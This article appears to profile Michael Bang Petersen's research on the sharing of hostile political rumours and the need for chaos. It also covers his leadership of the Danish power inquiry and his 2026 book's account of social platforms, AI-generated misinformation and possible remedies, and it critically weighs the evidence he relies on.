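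Hatred of opponents also can't easily explain the difference between the parties. Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news* reports that false news made up a tiny fraction of the news reaching users connected mostly to Democrats, but a substantially larger share for those who mostly followed pro-Republican accounts. Unless Republicans disliked Democrats far more than Democrats disliked Republicans, something else must have mattered too, such as how many false stories were available to each side.

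### The need for chaos

Some people share rumours that damage both parties, which makes little sense as partisan strategy. In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) attribute this to a need for chaos, a wish to destroy the existing order and start again. They measure it by asking how strongly people agree with seven statements. One is "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things", and another, about political and social institutions, includes the words "just let them all burn". Few people agree strongly. In the first sample, of 1,004 American adults, the average was .17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

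The article uses eight American surveys with 10,921 participants in total. In five of them, people read rumours that were circulating at the time, some about Democrats and some about Republicans. One was that Barack Obama had created a "shadow-government" to bring down Donald Trump, and another was that a Republican tax bill stopped Medicare from covering cancer treatment. With each additional standard deviation on the need for chaos scale, willingness to share the rumours rose by about 10 percentage points, and belief in them by about 7. This was true of rumours about either party, even among people who identified with the party under attack.

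The researchers also asked people why they would share particular rumours. Among people with the lowest need for chaos, Democrats and Republicans gave very different reasons, with gaps of about 35 percentage points. Republicans would share a rumour about Democrats to mobilise people against corrupt Democrats, while Democrats would share it to expose Republican lies. These differences disappeared among those with the highest need for chaos, and members of both parties were willing to use rumours against either side.

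Petersen and colleagues think the need for chaos arises when people who crave status feel pushed to the edge of society. Disorder may then look like an opportunity, since aggressive people do better in conflicts than in a stable hierarchy that has no place for them. In one survey, status-seeking was more strongly linked to the need for chaos among lonely people, and not linked to it among those who placed themselves at the top of society. In another, the best predictor was a feeling of losing one's own place in society, rather than concern for one's group.

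That survey also compared Black and white Americans. Black men had the highest average score (.30) and white women the lowest (.22), while white men (.25) reacted most strongly to several kinds of threat to their status. Part of the difference in averages may come from how the researchers recruited people, because the white sample was representative and the Black sample was a convenience sample.

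Someone who claims on the scale, as a joke, to enjoy destroying beautiful things may also joke that they would share a ridiculous rumour. Others may agree with every statement. To deal with such answers, Petersen and colleagues added reverse-worded statements in some surveys and repeated their analyses without the 5 per cent of people who scored highest. In one survey they also dropped people who admitted to giving humorous or insincere answers and those who rated four very different politicians identically.

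The link with sharing was significant in every survey, but it was weakest (4 percentage points) in the survey with the check for joking. The surveys differed in other ways, so the check may not be the reason. Still, the weaker result suggests that the average of 10 points could be too high.

The researchers also measured what people said they would share, rather than what they actually shared. They acknowledge this limitation and cite earlier work in which such answers correlated with actual sharing on Twitter. They also interviewed some people twice and found that when a person's need for chaos changed, so did their attitude to rumours. As with the repeated interviews in *Compliance without fear*, this rules out only fixed differences between people as an explanation.

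PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023) describes another study that found the basic association. The researchers were more cautious, writing that partisanship and chaos perhaps both played more nuanced roles than earlier research had suggested. They found no robust link between partisanship and sharing conspiracy theories, which fits poorly with the explanation that Osmundsen and colleagues favour.

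### Useful falsehoods or careless sharing?

In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood*, Petersen, Osmundsen and John Tooby (2021) offer an explanation for why people might prefer a false story to a true one. They argue that conflict between groups was common enough in human evolution to shape how people choose what to pass on. In a conflict, even a false story is useful if it rouses the group against its enemies, focuses everyone's attention on the same threat, or shows that the person telling it is loyal.

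A false story can even have an advantage over a true one, because its inventor can make the enemy as frightening as necessary, while an honest reporter is limited to what happened. Petersen and colleagues cite a review of ethnic riots by the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who concluded that hostile rumours mobilise people for violence more effectively than accurate information. The argument about loyalty is that people give better evidence of commitment when they repeat something outsiders find absurd or offensive, because they lose outsiders' respect by doing so. Repeating an accepted fact reveals little about whose side someone is on, since anyone can do it.

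The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have a simpler explanation for why people share false news. They think most people would rather share accurate news but are not thinking about accuracy while they scroll. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), they and their colleagues reported that people distinguish true from false headlines much better when they judge accuracy than when they decide what to share. Asking people to rate the accuracy of a single headline improved the quality of what they shared afterwards, including in a field experiment on Twitter.

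The effect of the accuracy prompt is good evidence that inattention causes some sharing of false news, because the researchers decided at random who received the prompt. A reminder about accuracy should not change the behavior of someone who knowingly spreads a falsehood to hurt an opponent. But the prompt reduces false sharing only somewhat, so much of it remains unexplained, and inattention alone does not explain why people who hate their opponents share the most false news.

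Some experimental evidence also supports Petersen's side. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, combined a field study of 1,308 Twitter users with two online experiments, with 1,735 and 1,637 participants. They found that people share more partisan news when they think their audience agrees with them, which fits the idea that sharing is a way to bond with allies. This is less direct evidence about falsehoods, since partisan news can be accurate and people may simply be avoiding arguments with followers who disagree.

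The need for chaos surveys come closer to testing whether truth matters to people who share rumours. People with high scores were less likely to say they had picked a rumour because it was close to the truth, and more likely to say they had picked it because it would mobilise people against groups they disliked or amuse their friends. These differences were small, at 3 or 4 percentage points per standard deviation. High scorers were also more inclined to believe the rumours, so many of them may not think they are spreading falsehoods.

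The two explanations probably apply to different people. Inattention is more plausible for someone who occasionally shares a false headline, and hostility for someone who shares them regularly and always against the same target. Petersen and colleagues conclude that fact-checking and small nudges cannot be the ultimate solution, and that politicians must address the frustrations people bring from offline life. That conclusion goes well beyond their data, because the surveys did not test whether reducing those frustrations would stop anyone from sharing rumours, whereas Pennycook and Rand have at least tested their nudge.

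## The inquiry into Danish democracy and his views on platforms and AI

In 2023 Petersen became head of the Danish power inquiry (Magtudredningen 2.0). Parliament ordered the first such inquiry in 1997, and researchers finished it in 2003, the year before Facebook launched.

### Who runs the inquiry

Parliament commissioned the new inquiry, and the government and the other parties in parliament agreed on its mandate in September 2022. According to Aarhus University's *Professor Michael Bang Petersen to head new audit of Danish Democracy*, the minister for higher education and science, Christina Egelund, then appointed Petersen to lead it on the recommendation of Independent Research Fund Denmark. This is why some profiles of him mention only the government and others only parliament.

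Four other professors lead the inquiry with him: Anne Skorkjær Binderkrantz, a political scientist at Aarhus; David Nicolas Hopmann, who studies political communication at the University of Southern Denmark; Nanna Mik-Meyer, a sociologist at Copenhagen Business School; and Lene Holm Pedersen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen. Their plan, *Projektplan for Magtudredningen 2.0* (Petersen, Binderkrantz and colleagues, 2023), has 15 themes. Petersen is responsible for the theme on social platforms and Hopmann for the one on tech giants.

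The work runs until 2028. The leaders spent the first phase choosing questions with the help of other researchers. About 30 short books are to summarise what is already known, and new studies and a final report will follow. The budget is 41.6 million kroner. The leaders calculated that matching the first inquiry's direct spending would have required 101.4 million, so they rely mostly on existing research.

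The Danish government's mandate, *Kommissorium for opdatering af magtudredningen* (2022), gives the five leaders the final say on theory, methods and topics. A follow-up group can comment on their plans but not overrule them. It includes the speaker of parliament, a member from each party, and people from business, trade unions and the media. *Referat fra møde i følgegruppen til magtudredningen* (2023), the minutes of one of its meetings, also lists Meta's head of policy for the Nordic countries. Petersen still criticised both politicians and platforms in 2026.

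In 2025 he co-wrote two of the inquiry's books: *Magt i et forandret Danmark* with Hopmann and Mik-Meyer, and *Det danske demokratis udfordringer* with Binderkrantz and Pedersen. The following year he told the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen that he was surprised by how much Danish democracy had weakened (Åsnes, 2026, *Fann forfall i demokratiet*). The findings so far included greater distance between voters and politicians and a fragmented public debate.

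### Activists and accelerators

Petersen's third book for the inquiry, *Når sociale platforme udfordrer demokratiet* ("When social platforms challenge democracy"; Petersen and Bechmann, 2026), came out in June 2026. In it, he and Anja Bechmann, a professor of media studies at Aarhus, review research on hateful debates and political misinformation. They leave out the benefits of social platforms because other books in the series cover them. Much of the Danish evidence on hostility comes from Petersen's research group, so the book is not an independent check on his earlier findings.

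Petersen and Bechmann compare the spread of hateful and false content to an engine with three accelerators. The engine is a small group of politically frustrated activists who produce most of the content. The accelerators are audiences, politicians and platforms, which spread it to millions of people who would not write such content themselves.

The activists seem to know what they are doing. In interviews with 25 Danes who had been hostile on social media, 22 expressed no regret, although people who were ashamed of their posts may have been less willing to take part. Some said they wrote online to spare their spouses from hearing them shout at the television. Danes who write hateful posts on Twitter are overrepresented in the criminal register, but they also had better school grades than other users and grew up in homes with more money and education.

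Audiences contribute to online hostility in two ways. First, they rarely object, and only about 20 per cent of people who see hateful comments tend to report them. Everyone benefits from a better debate whether or not they help improve it, so most people leave the effort to others. Second, they pay attention to conflict, much as drivers slow down to look at a crash on the other side of the motorway, and the platforms' algorithms learn from this attention.

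Attacks make up more than 6 per cent of comments on Danish politicians' Facebook pages, compared with about 4 per cent on news media pages and 1 per cent in groups about hobbies or local areas. When politicians attack their opponents in a post, the number of hateful comments rises by 660 per cent. Some politicians see an advantage in conflict, and one member of parliament told an interviewer that appealing to people's baser instincts could bring in 1,000 to 1,500 likes.

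A policy brief from the inquiry, Magtudredningen 2.0, exaggerates the evidence that hostile rhetoric gains politicians attention. According to the brief, politicians get four times as many interactions when they use hostile rhetoric themselves. The study described in the book found that posts with more hateful *comments* than average had almost four times as many interactions as the average post. A post that reaches many people will attract more comments of every kind, including hateful ones. The result therefore doesn't show how much attention a politician would gain by being more hostile.

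Platforms contribute to the spread of harmful content through weak moderation and their algorithms. When researchers reported illegal hate speech in Denmark, Facebook removed 15 per cent of it and X 27 per cent. Some algorithms show users more of whatever they already look at, while others push everyone's feed in the same direction. After Meta reduced political content in 2023, traffic from Facebook to news sites worldwide fell by 48 per cent. Meta's algorithms also showed users less untrustworthy content in this period, so platforms can slow its spread as well as speed it up.

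Petersen and Bechmann argue that activists log on because they are angry, rather than becoming angry once they are there. This fits the finding that people are about equally hostile online and offline, but the distinction between causing hostility and amplifying it is not so clear. If hostile posts win attention, people have a reason to write more of them. Petersen and Bechmann accept that platforms have changed these incentives, and they cite studies in which the spread of digital platforms had a small polarising effect, but nobody knows how much of the hostility would remain without the platforms.

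### What the Danish figures measure

According to a 2022 survey by Andresen, Petersen and others at Aarhus, cited in the book, 88 per cent of Danish Facebook users have seen hateful comments aimed at strangers, and 23 per cent say they have been targets themselves. Someone who has seen one hateful comment counts as much in these figures as someone who sees them every day.

Petersen and Bechmann doubt that all of the 23 per cent were direct targets, because far fewer people write anything on a platform. Many probably felt targeted by remarks about their sex, ethnicity, home town or opinions. Members of parliament are much more exposed. 67 per cent report intimidating messages on social platforms, and 15 per cent report threats.

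In the same survey, 63 per cent said that hateful comments made them want to withdraw from debates. The figure was the same for targets and witnesses, though among witnesses it was higher for women (72 per cent) than for men (55 per cent). Petersen and Bechmann see this as a greater danger to democracy than polarisation, because it leaves the debate to the most aggressive people. But the wish to withdraw was only weakly related to how much hate people had seen, which Petersen and Bechmann take to mean that even a little hate puts people off. It could also mean that many people dislike political arguments and would avoid them anyway. The 63 per cent figure also does not measure how many people actually withdrew.

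The policy brief puts misinformation at about 1 per cent of all information in Danish networks. The book makes a narrower claim, that 1 per cent of links in open Danish Facebook groups and pages went to sources that had previously published something fact-checkers found to be false. This measure includes true stories from those sources and leaves out false claims that nobody has checked. Another study found that misinformation made up only 0.06 per cent of what Danes saw in their Facebook feeds between 2017 and 2022. Petersen and Bechmann warn against concluding from such figures that the problem is negligible, because fact-checkers have time to examine only a small part of what circulates.

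The claim about superspreaders comes from a study by Halling, Rasmussen and Petersen, who traced more than 80 per cent of the hate on Danish Twitter (now X) to 1 per cent of users. They also found that 10 per cent of users wrote all the posts. On a platform with 10,000 users and 1,000 hateful posts, this would mean:

| | Users | Hateful posts | Posts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most hateful 1% | 100 | 800 | 8 |
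| Others who post | 900 | 200 | 0.22 |
| Users who never post | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |

The top 100 users write about 400 times as many hateful posts per person as everyone else. Compared only with other people who post, they write 36 times as many. Hate is still very concentrated, but the first ratio is much higher because it includes the many users who never write anything.

Some concentration of sharing is normal for any kind of content. In an American study, 1 per cent of Twitter users shared 75 per cent of the links to false news sites, but 1 per cent also shared 30 per cent of the links to trustworthy ones.

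In a press release from Aarhus Universitetsforlag (2026), the book's publisher, Petersen said that superspreaders, who make up 1 per cent of users, account for large parts of the problematic content. He has good evidence for this about hate on Danish Twitter. In open Danish Facebook groups, 0.2 per cent of users wrote 30 per cent of the hateful content, and everyone else wrote the other 70 per cent. The evidence on misinformation is mostly American.

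### AI and doubt about information

The book also covers AI. Petersen shares these views with Bechmann, whose earlier work was the starting point for the chapter on how platforms operate.

They point out that platforms were using AI, and that it was shaping political debate, long before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The algorithms that rank posts learn from what users click on, share and linger over, and predict what will keep them on the platform. If people stop to look at an angry post, the algorithm shows similar posts to others, who also stop to look.

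Generative AI adds what Petersen and Bechmann call systemic misinformation, meaning that people can never be sure whether content on a lightly moderated platform is true. They argue that chatbots produce what sounds authentic rather than accurate, and that slanted training data can favour particular ideologies or products. They describe chatbots as statistically guessing the next word without really understanding how the answer relates to established facts. This description is a poor guide to how often current systems make errors, especially now that many search for information before answering.

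They also discuss deliberate manipulation by governments and interest groups, which can use AI agents and fake accounts to make content look popular. These groups can also try to influence what chatbots say by adding or removing material in the data companies use to train them.

The book's evidence that people struggle to recognise AI-made content is fairly consistent:

- In a 2024 Danish study, participants did no better than chance at telling whether images were AI-made. Younger people and those who had tried an AI service did somewhat better.
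- Chein and colleagues found in 2024 that people correctly identified 61 per cent of human texts but only 53 per cent of AI texts.
- Köbis and colleagues found in 2021 that people judged 57.6 per cent of videos correctly and overestimated their own ability. Warning them about the dangers of deepfakes did not help.

The technology has improved since these studies, so people probably do no better today. But failing to recognise an AI-made image is different from believing a false story. An artificial picture may illustrate something true, and people often reject claims that conflict with what they already think. Petersen and Bechmann conclude that a single piece of misinformation probably has very little effect on most people's opinions. Their evidence includes an analysis of 49 field experiments in which American campaign contact and advertising had no effect on how people voted. But most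 of the evidence concerns ordinary political messages from before generative AI, so it can't show how persuasive a chatbot is when it adapts its arguments to one person.

They worry more about information scepticism, a general doubt that extends to correct information. In an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), about half of the people who watched a deepfake of Barack Obama were not deceived, but many were left uncertain, and this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing true reports as fake. Research cited in the book suggests this can work unless there is clear evidence of what happened.

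These studies show how AI could make people more sceptical, but not that it has done so in Denmark. Nearly half of Danes worry that the news they see may be false, but people with this worry may still believe accurate news. The book also has no comparable figure from before generative AI.

Public warnings may be part of the problem. In a Danish experiment, alarmist messages about misinformation made people more worried about it and about AI. They also increased support for democracy, although studies in other countries had suggested the opposite effect. According to the policy brief, scepticism can grow when public debate presents misinformation as being everywhere. The brief also includes the statement that ordinary users cannot tell whether images and videos are AI-made, which could have a similar effect.

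### Remedies and objections

The project plan rules out concrete policy solutions but allows the researchers to outline possible directions, with their advantages and drawbacks. The last chapter of the book mostly keeps to this, and Petersen and Bechmann raise many of the objections themselves.

They want authorities to enforce existing EU law, including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms. The platforms are rich and have political support in Washington. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs if the EU did not relax its digital rules, and by early 2026 the EU was considering simplifications and delays.

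A more basic limit on enforcement is that most of the hostile content is legal. The Danish think tank Justitia found that very few comments on social platforms broke the law, so platforms could remove everything illegal and leave most of the hostility in place. The DSA also covers wider risks to public debate, but using it against legal posts would raise concerns about free speech. Petersen and Bechmann suggest making such posts less visible or letting users choose how much conflict they see. They also warn that a future European government could misuse control over platforms.

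Strong public service media can correct false stories and give most people a reliable alternative. They are less likely to help people who distrust established media, whom Petersen and Bechmann consider more vulnerable to misinformation.

Politicians could agree to avoid hostile and misleading posts and to take responsibility for their comment sections. But the more politicians hold back, the more attention goes to one who doesn't. Petersen and Bechmann hope that Denmark's tradition of cooperation between parties will make such an agreement possible, but admit it would be hard to keep.

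They see European platforms as a long-term solution at best. Few people want to leave a platform while their friends and favourite sources of information are still there. Diaspora, Ello and BeReal all attracted users who were protesting against the big platforms, but then lost them. If only some groups move, public debate may become more divided. Commercial pressure looks weak too, since very few users left when Meta relaxed its moderation.

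Another proposal is to label AI-made content and register it in a searchable database. This would help with ordinary uses of AI, but not with people who set out to deceive, since they have no reason to label their work. If labels became common, people might even trust unlabelled fakes more.

Finally, Petersen and Bechmann want politicians to reduce the social tensions that they think motivate the activists. They rely partly on the 30-country study, in which people in more unequal countries reported more hostility. Denmark fits this pattern less well because, by their account, economic inequality there has risen since the turn of the century but dislike of opposing parties has not.

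### His role in technology policy

The government has had an expert group to advise it on technology, separate from the inquiry Petersen leads. He is not among the 11 members listed in the group's interim report, *Democratic control over big tech business models* (2023). He influences technology policy through research, public debate and the policy briefs that the inquiry sends to members of parliament with each book.

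The expert group also had a different emphasis, tracing many digital problems to business models that depend on collecting data and holding users' attention. It recommended banning targeted advertising based on personal profiles, turning off features such as autoplay by default, and adding a button that shows posts in chronological order. Petersen and Bechmann agree that the profit motive is a serious problem and that users should have more control. But if they are right about where the hostility comes from, such changes would mainly make it less visible without making the activists less angry.
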